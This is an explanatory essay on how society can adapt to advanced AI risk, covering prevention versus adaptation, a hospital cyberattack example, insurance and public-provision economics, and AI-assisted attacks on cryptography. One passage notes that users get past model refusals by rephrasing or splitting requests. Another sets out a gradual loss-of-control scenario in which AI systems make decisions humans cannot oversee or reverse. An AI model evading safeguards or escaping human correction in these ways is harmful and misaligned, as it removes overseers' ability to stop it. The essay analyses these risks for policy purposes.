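# Adapting to advanced AI risk: substitution, insurance and public provision

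## What it means to adapt to AI risk

Adapting to AI risk means reducing the expected harm from AI systems while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. For example, software can now imitate a person's voice, so a bank might adapt by calling customers back before making a large transfer. Prevention works earlier, by changing which AI capabilities developers build or who gets them. A law against releasing a dangerous model is prevention, and so is training a model to refuse certain requests.

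Work on risks from the most advanced AI systems has mostly concerned prevention, but some harm will probably occur whatever developers and regulators do. People who accept this disagree about who should deal with that harm. Some would leave it to households and firms, some to insurers and some to the state. Others hold that preparation cannot make up for weak prevention.

### From capability to harm

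*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to a bad outcome into five steps. Its running example is spear phishing, or sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. Each kind of measure acts just before the step it is meant to stop or weaken.

| Step | In the phishing example | Kind of measure | Example of a measure |
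|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | Prevention | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users | Prevention | Release it in stages, or only through a service the company monitors |
| Use | A criminal has the model write messages to an arms manufacturer's staff | Adaptation: avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find; threaten punishment |
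| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the manufacturer's files | Adaptation: defence | Train staff, flag suspect messages, limit who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Adaptation: remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones |

Punishment counts as avoidance, even though courts impose it after the harm, because its value lies in deterring people. The line between defence and remedy is less firm than the table suggests. A backup copy of files is a remedy if the harm in question is a break-in, but a defence if the harm is the loss of the files. Bernardi's team accept that one sequence of events can fit the steps in several valid ways, and they advise choosing the harm of interest first and then classifying everything else in relation to it.

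The word "mitigation" can cause confusion because its meaning varies by field. Climate economists use it for cutting emissions, which is prevention, and count flood defences as adaptation. Writers on AI and computer security often use it for anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a member of the same team, uses this broader sense even for climate, where it refers to adapting to "mitigate" the harms of a changing climate.

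### Why prevention may not be enough

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for putting more effort into adaptation. One is that training an AI system to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 required. A rule that applied to every system above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals, an outcome the researchers consider impractical and undesirable.

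This argument concerns a fixed level of capability and has less force at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Bernardi's team concede that restrictions on whichever systems are leading may stay feasible for longer. Such restrictions provide time before a capability becomes common, which some researchers call an adaptation buffer.

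Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them. Where anyone can download a model's trained parameters (an "open-weight" model), a small team can often strip out the safeguards cheaply, and nobody can recall the model after its release. Users of closed models get round refusals by wording their requests cleverly. Models can also leak online, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Safeguards have continued to fail since 2024. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks on them have become harder, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

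The remaining reason to adapt is that even prevention that works restricts beneficial uses along with dangerous ones. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a vaccine. Limits on open release likewise sacrifice some innovation and outside scrutiny. If society can make the dangerous use harder or less damaging, it can keep more of the benefit. How much this should count depends on the harm. A few more fraudulent emails may be acceptable in exchange for a useful writing tool, but it is hard to say the same of a pandemic.

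Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses responses, implements them, measures whether they work, and then returns to the risks that remain. Assessment can begin before a system exists, for instance with reports of large training runs, and continue through pre-release tests, usage data and incident records. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H acted early when they funded work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws.

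The paper defines resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle, while Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The definitions are compatible, since a society that cannot withstand a shock or recover from it has not adapted well. Measurement is currently the weak part of the cycle. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks, and many of their examples come from dangers unrelated to AI.

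### Three instruments and one hospital network

Suppose a network of hospitals keeps its patient records in one piece of software, and attackers can use AI to find a way in. This scenario is realistic. In April 2026 the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found 38 flaws in OpenEMR, a free records system that more than 100,000 medical providers use. Two had the highest possible severity score, and attackers could have used the flaws to read and rewrite patient data. AISLE sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in making the finding sound serious, but it also worked with OpenEMR on the repairs.

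The network could turn to substitution, which here means replacing a system, supplier or practice that AI has made vulnerable with a safer one, not replacing workers with AI. It might move to different software, or keep paper forms and trained staff ready in case the computers fail. Romanian hospitals had to fall back on paper in February 2024, when attackers encrypted the data of 26 hospitals through a records system they shared. According to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Knocks 100 Romanian Hospitals Offline*, which mentions no use of AI, one cancer hospital registered more than 180 admissions on paper in a day. Most of the hospitals also had recent backups, though one hospital's were missing the last 12 days. Economists class backups as self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, rather than self-protection, which makes the loss less likely.

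When a cyberattack struck a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, in 2026, staff switched to paper and kept the emergency room open, but the hospital still had to send critical patients elsewhere (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026). Such a fallback seems to preserve routine work better than care for the patients most at risk.

The network could also buy insurance, so that after an attack the insurer pays some of the costs, such as lost income or new computers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* classes insurance as a remedy, which is accurate for the financial losses it covers. A payout does not by itself restore a missing allergy record or treat a patient whose ambulance went to another town. However, an insurer may demand better security before it sells a policy, and Bengio and colleagues list insurance among the measures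 that could encourage investment in safety.

Under public provision, the state pays for protection or supplies it directly. Patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws, is an obvious candidate. Critical security updates take an average of 491 days to reach hospital equipment, according to *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). Security teams lack staff, and clinicians put off updates for fear of disrupting their work. This delay is more dangerous if AI can find flaws quickly. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is therefore paying for tools that help hospitals detect and repair flaws. The project Hodson describes has $6.9 million for its first phase and will use simulations of hospital activity to work out which machines to patch first, and when.

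Other public help is more direct. In October 2026 the White House extended its cybersecurity model for Texas water systems to hospitals. Its Project Lifeline 250 will give South Carolina hospitals free cybersecurity assistance, with support from industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). Small and rural health organisations are among the most vulnerable operators of US critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). The US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, takes a less direct approach. Its *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) directs hospitals to voluntary security goals and to guidance on working through computer downtime. Governments can also help during an attack. During the Romanian attack, the national cybersecurity directorate told hospitals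 to isolate infected machines, preserve the evidence and restore from backups, and advised them not to pay the ransom.

Four terms from economics explain why the choice among these instruments is difficult.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. If one hospital neglects its security and attackers use it to reach the shared records system, the other hospitals and their patients bear much of the damage. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers likewise bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their systems create.

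A *public good* protects everyone once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. A repair to free software such as OpenEMR is close to a pure public good because every clinic can install it. Each clinic therefore has reason to wait for another to fund the repair, so private buyers fund too few repairs.

*Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A hospital that expects its insurer or the government to pay for recovery from a cyberattack may postpone patching its software.

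*Correlated losses* affect many policyholders at once. An insurer can predict its yearly bill for hospital fires fairly well because fires rarely hit many hospitals at the same time. But a single flaw in shared software can produce a hundred claims in a weekend, and pooling them does not make the total predictable.

### Four kinds of risk

The instruments work better against some dangers from AI than others. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as in the break-in at the hospital network. Defences against misuse can be effective, but attackers study them and look for ways around them. AI helps both attackers and defenders, and it is still uncertain which side gains more.

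In an *accident*, an AI system does harm that nobody intended. For example, an assistant that drafts clinical notes might record the wrong dose. Accidents are probably the easiest harms to adapt to, because mistakes recur, staff can report them, and no adversary is trying to defeat the checks. This advantage shrinks if thousands of hospitals use the same assistant and it makes the same mistake in all of them.

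A *failure of shared systems* is the breakdown of software, a network or a supplier on which many organisations depend. Either misuse or an accident can cause one. In Romania, 74 further health facilities lost their internet connection while investigators checked whether the attack had reached them. Spare capacity helps against such failures, but one organisation's preparations may do little good if its neighbours have made none. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

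*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bernardi and colleagues examine a gradual version as one of three illustrative cases, alongside election manipulation and attacks on infrastructure. They make no claim about how likely each case is or how good the proposed measures are.

In their account, institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than the people it replaces, starting with company boards and then perhaps ministries and military commands. This reliance leads to more reliance, because institutions bring in AI auditors as the systems' work becomes too complicated for people to check. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The result could be a series of bad decisions, such as the escalation of a war, or a population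 that has forgotten how to manage its own affairs. If the systems pursue goals incompatible with human ones, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

For avoidance, the paper proposes that regulators limit automation in certain industries and government roles until the systems prove trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. Its defences include a legal requirement that a human take part in certain decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for the launch of nuclear weapons. Auditors would examine important AI decisions before anyone acted on them, and the law would protect employees who report problems. The paper's defences also include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish. This measure is hard to classify, because it changes how developers build the systems and most readers would call it prevention.

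As a remedy, government agencies would remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as in antitrust enforcement, and shared incident reports would help institutions spot scattered failures. This could work against a single company whose AI management had gone wrong, but it requires an agency that still has the power to intervene, and a complete loss of control leaves no such agency. Compensation has the same problem, because someone must be able to pay it and enforce payment. Nearly all useful adaptation to this risk therefore has to happen at the avoidance and defence stages, while people can still take decisions back.

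## How economists weigh prevention, adaptation and insurance

Economists treat protection against harm as something people buy. More protection costs more and leaves a smaller expected loss, and the best amount is the one at which the two add up to the least. If prevention and adaptation are both available, the total to minimise is

x + y + p(x)L(y)

where x is spending on prevention, y is spending on adaptation, p(x) is the probability of the loss and L(y) is its size. Prevention lowers p and adaptation lowers L, both with diminishing returns. The product p(x)L(y) is the expected loss.

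If the cheapest combination includes some of each, it satisfies two conditions:

−p′(x)L(y) = 1

−p(x)L′(y) = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in probability from one more dollar of prevention, and L′(y) is the change in the loss from one more dollar of adaptation. The first condition means that the last dollar spent on prevention cuts the expected loss by one dollar, and the second means the same for adaptation. Anyone who spends less than this passes up protection that would cut the expected loss by more than it costs.

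Whether prevention is justified depends partly on the size of the loss, and whether adaptation is justified depends partly on its probability. Good backups therefore reduce the benefit of stopping an attack, and a lower chance of attack reduces the benefit of backups. Economists call two such measures substitutes, using the word more broadly than when one records system replaces another.

Suppose the hospital network faces a 10% chance of losing $1 million. Spending $20,000 on prevention halves the chance, and spending $20,000 on adaptation halves the loss.

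| Choice | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost | Total cost if 800 is beyond recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prevention only | 20 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Adaptation only | 20 | 50 | 70 | 110 |
| Both | 40 | 25 | 65 | 85 |

Either measure alone costs 20 and reduces expected losses by 50. Once the network has one of them, adding the other saves only 25 more. The second measure is still just worth buying at 20, but if each cost 30, the network would stop after one. Weak prevention therefore strengthens the case for adaptation, because if the preventive measure stops working, the backups again save 50.

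The last column shows a loss of 1,000 that includes 800 nobody can restore, such as the deaths of patients. Adaptation can halve only the other 200. It cuts the loss to 900 and the expected loss from 100 to 90, so the network would pay 20 to save 10. Prevention keeps its full value because it stops the whole loss. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of private computers, however, further spending on x may hardly change p, leaving adaptation as the only useful purchase.

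The model distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the probability of harm, from self-insurance, which lowers its severity. This distinction does not exactly match the path from AI development to harm. A firewall lowers the probability of a break-in, so it counts as prevention in the model, but a hospital that installs one is adapting, because it has not changed any AI system.

### Shared costs and worst cases

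The basic model assumes that the price of one measure does not depend on the other, and that the buyer cares only about the average outcome. Chong (2026) drops both assumptions in *Strategic Risk Reduction*. More of one measure makes the other more expensive if prevention and recovery compete for the same IT staff, but cheaper if one security upgrade does the preparatory work for both. If the saving is large enough, the two measures become complements instead of substitutes.

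Chong's test for this is the sign of

c_xy + 1/(1 − α)

The term c_xy is the change in the cost of a little more severity reduction when the buyer also reduces the probability a little more. It is negative when the measures share costs. The confidence level α measures how much the buyer focuses on bad outcomes, and it is zero for a buyer who considers only the average. The second term is 1 when α is zero and 10 when α is 90%. The measures are substitutes if the sum is positive and complements if it is negative, so a buyer who worries mostly about disasters needs much larger shared savings before the measures become complements.

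The way an organisation measures its risk can matter even more. Many financial firms use Value-at-Risk, the figure that losses will stay at or below with a chosen probability. At a 95% level, the hospital network's prevention brings the chance of loss down to 5%, so the loss of 1,000 drops out of the measure and prevention alone looks ideal, at a total cost of 20. At a 99% level, halving the chance of loss doesn't change the measure, so the network would buy only adaptation. Chong proves that under Value-at-Risk the best plan is always prevention alone, adaptation alone or neither, however the costs interact. This is a defect of the measure, which at the 95% level ignores the remaining 5% chance of losing 1,000.

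Tail Value-at-Risk instead averages losses over the worst share of outcomes. For the worst tenth, the network's total cost is 1,000 with neither measure, 520 with one and 290 with both. The measures are still substitutes, because the second reduces the cost by less than the first, but using both is now clearly best.

A plan can meet both conditions without being the cheapest, because probability multiplied by severity is not a convex function. Chong therefore compares several candidate plans, including those that use only one measure.

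### Adding an insurance policy

Chong leaves out market insurance. The classic paper covering it alongside prevention and adaptation is *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. They introduced the distinction between self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its severity. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, restates their two main results, that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes but market insurance and self-protection can be complements.

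Insurance replaces self-insurance because both cost money in good times and leave the owner better off after a disaster, so the owner compares their prices. A fair price for cover against a 10% risk is 10 cents per dollar of cover. The insurer then adds a margin for its expenses and capital, and this margin grows when losses are correlated. Backups that halve a loss of 1,000 let the network buy 500 less cover. At the fair price this saves 50 in premiums, more than the 20 that the backups cost, so the network keeps them. If the government subsidised cover down to 3 cents, the backups would save only 15 in premiums and the network would drop them, even though they would still cut the expected loss by 50.

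Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss but doesn't move money from good times to bad. Suppose the network pays 100 for full cover. If the insurer checks its security and prices accordingly, spending 20 on prevention lowers the fair premium to 50, leaving the network 30 better off. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the network has no financial reason to spend the 20.

The owner of an insured network might even take more care than the owner of an uninsured one. An uninsured owner may spend 20 on prevention and still suffer the loss of 1,000, ending up 1,020 poorer, so an owner close to bankruptcy might prefer to keep the 20. Insurance removes the risk of paying for prevention and still bearing the loss. If the premium also falls with care, prevention becomes a safe way to save money.

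Ehrlich and Becker express the price of insurance as the good-times income that a buyer gives up for each dollar received after a loss. If the probability of loss is p, the fair price is p/(1 − p), or about 11 cents at a probability of 10% and 5 cents at 5%. The blog Healthcare Economist uses the derivative to show that this price falls as buyers take more care. It also reports Ehrlich and Becker's warning that insurance will usually discourage self-protection when insurers cannot observe it. In a 2012 passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, Ehrlich and Yong Yin considered rewards for care unlikely in typical health insurance, where premiums depend on the whole community's costs. They also showed that people may buy no insurance if self-insurance or self-protection works well enough.

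The condition is hard to meet for AI risks. An insurer would have to know which precautions make an attack less likely, verify that a hospital has taken them, and update its prices as attackers' tools improve. How much less care policyholders take when insurers fail to do this is an empirical question.

Real buyers also follow the theory only roughly. *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance* reports an experiment in which a higher price per unit of insurance moved people towards self-insurance. But they aimed for a stable total amount of coverage from the two, rather than following the model and spending until the last dollar on each brought the same benefit. A subsidy or tax would therefore probably push people in the predicted direction, but economists should not rely on the model for the exact amounts.

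### Staying, preparing or leaving

None of these models includes a government or the option to abandon the vulnerable system. *A model of adaptation to climate risks for transportation* (Lindsey, 2026) includes both. It concerns railways, roads and waterways exposed to extreme weather rather than AI, but it is the closest formal match to the choice among substitution, insurance and public provision.

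Travellers and shippers prefer one route, which a shock may disrupt, and they can respond in three ways. Group N uses the risky route, buys insurance, and during a shock either accepts poor service or goes without. Group A also uses the route and buys insurance, but pays in advance for a fallback, such as road transport for a rail customer. Group O always uses an alternative route, which Lindsey assumes is free of risk. For the hospital network, the equivalents are keeping and insuring its records software, doing the same with paper forms and trained staff in reserve, or moving to other software.

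A user's choice depends on how difficult it is to arrange a fallback and how much the safe alternative costs. Users with a cheap alternative switch to it. Among those who don't switch, users who can easily arrange a fallback do so, and the rest rely on insurance. Insurers charge the fair price plus a margin. The government can subsidise insurance or strengthen the infrastructure, which lowers the probability of a shock.

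Lindsey calls the fallback self-protection, but in Ehrlich and Becker's terms it is self-insurance, because it reduces the loss from a shock rather than the shock's probability. Lindsey finds that fallbacks and insurance are substitutes for Group A, which fits Ehrlich and Becker's result. At a fair premium the two together cover the whole loss, and at a higher premium users leave part of it uncovered. Users buy no insurance if the premium is high enough or the fallback cheap enough, and they rely on insurance alone if fallbacks are too expensive.

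In Lindsey's numerical example, 5,379 of roughly 10,000 users avoid the risky route. When users underestimate the risk, only 4,263 avoid it, and both groups that stay on it get larger. This underestimation is a reason for government to step in even where users bear all of their own losses. Lindsey compares an insurance subsidy with better infrastructure for users who underestimate the risk, and finds that welfare rises more when people can change their fallback and route as well as their insurance. But users who find fallbacks difficult may do better when everyone can adjust only their insurance.

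Two of Lindsey's assumptions are harder to accept for AI. The first is that the probability of a shock does not depend on how many people use a service. This is reasonable for a storm that hits a railway, but criminals may well target the most widely used records system, so the probability of an attack can depend on how many hospitals keep using it. The second is that users can switch to a risk-free alternative, which is unlikely because AI that finds flaws in one program can also examine its replacement. Lindsey's possible extensions include congestion, further losses to supply chains, and the moral hazard created when government compensates users after a shock for some of their uninsured losses. Congestion could also affect hospitals, when one hospital's patients go to the next.

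### Spending to avoid extinction

An insurer can pay a hospital for its losses because the rest of the economy is intact. A whole country may not be able to rely on insurance in this way, and *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends Ehrlich and Becker's analysis to countries that cannot buy any. Insurance is impossible for humanity as a whole, because no one outside it could pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers this extreme case, in which AI either kills everyone or does not.

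Society divides its income between consumption and spending that reduces the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending is at its best level when the satisfaction that people give up by consuming a dollar less equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

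s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

The share of GDP spent on reducing the risk is s. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk that remains is δ, and V is the value, in years of consumption, of people's remaining lives.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and the average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so V is roughly 180. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk and supposes that 1% more spending lowers it by at least 0.01%. Society should then spend roughly 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP a year.

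This estimate treats effectiveness and risk as fixed, but both change as society spends more. In the full model, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of the removable part. At these baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, in which the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

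These figures come from the March 2025 text. Jones is more cautious in the abstract of his published chapter, where he claims that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, also reports an average slightly above 8% and no spending in about a third of the simulations. Jones told Gilson that the right number is far above current spending but impossible to state exactly.

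The reason is that most of the inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | Assumed; lower than the typical answer in a survey of AI researchers |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | Half | None to all | Assumed |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Half | 0 to 99% | Assumed |
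| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Assumed |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 | Regulators' value of a life |

Only the last has much empirical basis, and even there Jones has to apply a figure from ordinary safety policy to the death of everyone at once. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

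The 8.1% is therefore an average over ranges that Jones chose, and the limits of those ranges are not based on data. When Jones raises the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. The rough estimate of 1.8% is just as sensitive to its inputs, since halving either the effectiveness or the risk halves the estimate.

In Jones's approximation, the best amount to spend is zero whenever the first dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of expected lives. At the baseline values, the first dollar saves about three dollars' worth. If spending were five times less effective, it would save only 60 cents' worth, and the best amount would be zero. So high stakes alone don't justify large budgets, because someone must also have an effective way to spend the money.

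Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, takes up this point in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari 2023), a set of slides with an evidently mistaken date. He marks the 0.01 for effectiveness with two question marks and asks whether biases in how people state probabilities, or in how researchers word the questions, distort expert surveys of the risk. Covid-19, which Jones uses as a comparison, had identifiable deaths and well-defined response costs, but it is less clear what an investment against AI extinction would consist of.

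Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI. Jones assumes that development goes ahead. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a related model that also supports very large safety budgets, but in which the best choice is sometimes not to develop transformative AI at all. Lashkari's list of omissions also includes people's dislike of unknown odds and the chance to learn about the danger while adopting the technology. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled this kind of learning.

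### Giving adaptation its own term

Jones's model includes only one kind of spending to reduce risk, which he calls mitigation. It covers anything that lowers the chance of extinction, so AI safety research and a stockpile of vaccines against an engineered virus would come out of the same budget. The model also holds the severity of the catastrophe fixed. It therefore cannot show how to divide money between prevention and adaptation, and quoting 8% or 15.8% of GDP as a budget for either one misuses it.

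A modest extension would separate them. Let λ be the share of future welfare that a catastrophe would destroy, and let spending on adaptation reduce λ while spending on prevention reduces δ. Jones's condition then becomes two:

prevention share/(1 − s) = η₁ × δ × λ × V

adaptation share/(1 − s) = η₂ × δ × λ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on prevention and adaptation combined, η₁ is the percentage fall in the risk when prevention spending rises by 1%, and η₂ is the percentage fall in the damage when adaptation spending rises by 1%.

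Dividing one equation by the other cancels the risk and the value of life, so the ratio of the two budgets equals η₁/η₂. People who disagree greatly about the probability of disaster would disagree about the total budget, but they could still agree on how to split it if they agreed on how well each kind of spending works.

For extinction, λ is 1 however much society has spent on recovery, so η₂ is zero and adaptation of this kind gets nothing. This is the limiting case of the example with 800 beyond recovery. For a catastrophe that most people survive, λ is below 1 and adaptation may warrant a large share. The case for prevention also weakens somewhat. If λ is one half, the rough 1.8% for prevention becomes 0.9%. η₂ is probably the least known number of all, because Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks.

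### More than one catastrophe

Jones's calculation covers only AI. A government could repeat it for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that funding every programme whose benefit exceeds its cost can be a mistake, even if each calculation is correct.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert only one of them. It would give up 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because people who have already sacrificed 40% find any further sacrifice much more painful.

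Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worthwhile on its own, because society would pay up to 40% to avert either catastrophe. But once society has committed to averting one, it would pay at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than 35%. The best policy is therefore to avert one catastrophe and accept the other, although averting both is still better than averting neither.

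Averting the most serious catastrophe first and working down the list does not reliably give the best policy. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, averting the first of three catastrophes has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could avert only one, it should choose that one, but the best policy overall is to avert the other two and leave the first alone. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a dam because a dam hardly changes national consumption, but a programme that costs 15.8% of GDP changes it a great deal. The figure for AI therefore depends on what else society is paying for.

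Other dangers can raise or lower the value of reducing AI risk. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second catastrophe raises the value of averting the first if people are fairly averse to risk, because it makes people poorer in the future and poorer people value protection more. Society would pay 40% to avert the first catastrophe when it also faces the second, and 33% when it doesn't. In Jones's model, another threat that might kill everyone lowers the value of AI safety, because it shortens the lives that AI safety would save. Jones expects this effect to be small if the other threats are small.

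Some measures protect against several catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck allow for this in an extension, giving the example of work against nuclear terrorism that might also help avert bioterrorism. This seems to matter especially for adaptation. Hospitals that can run on paper are better prepared for a cyberattack, a power cut or a flood, whereas a rule about what an AI model may be trained to do addresses only AI. An analysis confined to AI would therefore count only part of the value of preparing hospitals to run on paper.

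Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They describe the literature on likelihoods and costs as very limited. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows that which threats are worth averting depends in a complicated way on how risk-averse and patient society is assumed to be.

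## The case for letting households and firms move away from vulnerable systems

A government that divides a budget among catastrophes must know how likely each one is and what each measure would save. Supporters of markets doubt that any ministry can know this for millions of users. But a hospital knows which machines it could do without for a day, and a bank knows how many of its customers identify themselves by voice alone. Each also keeps much of the benefit of its own precautions. A developer that holds back a dangerous model bears the loss, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so users usually have a stronger incentive to adapt than developers have to prevent harm.

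On this view, prices and losses can replace a central plan. If an insurer charges clinics more for running old software, or customers leave a bank after a fraud, the clinic or bank has a reason to change systems without an official having to list unsafe products. Those who want to change are also potential customers for anyone who invents something safer.

Economists have worked out this argument in detail for climate change. A family in New Delhi can adapt by buying a fan, and a household on the Louisiana coast can adapt by moving inland. Because warming harms each place and trade differently, such choices can suit local conditions better than a single plan, although communities have so far adapted less than one would expect from this argument. Cheap insurance, price controls and disaster relief weaken the incentive to adapt because they hide the cost of staying somewhere dangerous. Government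 still has a role, because information about risk is a public good and inventors may avoid developing a product unless someone guarantees payment in advance.

Few authors defend this view in full for AI. Even Bernardi and colleagues, who want more effort put into adaptation, rely on regulators and courts for many of their measures. The view is still worth testing because households and firms will have to carry out most substitutions, whoever pays for them.

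### What a switch requires

To leave a vulnerable system, a hospital has to learn that the system is vulnerable, find a safer one, and pay to move its data, equipment and staff across. It usually also has to keep the old system for a while, to read old records or as a fallback if the new one fails. Cryptography offers good evidence on these steps, because researchers can estimate the resources an attack would need and engineers already have a replacement.

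RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into the two primes that produce it. The longer the number, measured in bits, the harder the task. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the prime factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found on 19 September with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude's job was to adapt existing software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, meaning the work of one processor for 30 years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

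The factoring of RSA-896 was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to attack by many organisations with large stocks of data-centre processors. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents and the cryptographers working with them found cheaper ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

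Most web users moved away from short RSA keys long ago. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, notes that the web's certificate system dropped 1024-bit keys over a decade ago and that the usual minimum is now 2048 bits. The remaining danger is presumably in older equipment and software that nobody has updated. McPherrin factored a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser began to trust in March 1999. Researchers factored a 512-bit number later that year, but Netscape didn't remove the key until 2002. Few users could have judged the key for themselves, so they depended on Netscape to move them away from it.

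An unsafe system is easiest to abandon before anyone has adopted it. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

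For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of the reason to choose HAWK. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day after confirming the attack (The Hacker News, 2026), and no software in use had to change.

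HAWK offers some support for relying on markets, since a private company paid for the test and the designers responded at once. But NIST, the US standards agency, had created the demand that drew in those designers when it asked for new signature methods in 2022. The case also adds to the doubts about Lindsey's risk-free alternative, since HAWK was itself meant to help users move away from older cryptography.

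### Moving the internet to new cryptography

A much larger substitution began in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice and a statement in which eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged everyone to move as soon as possible.

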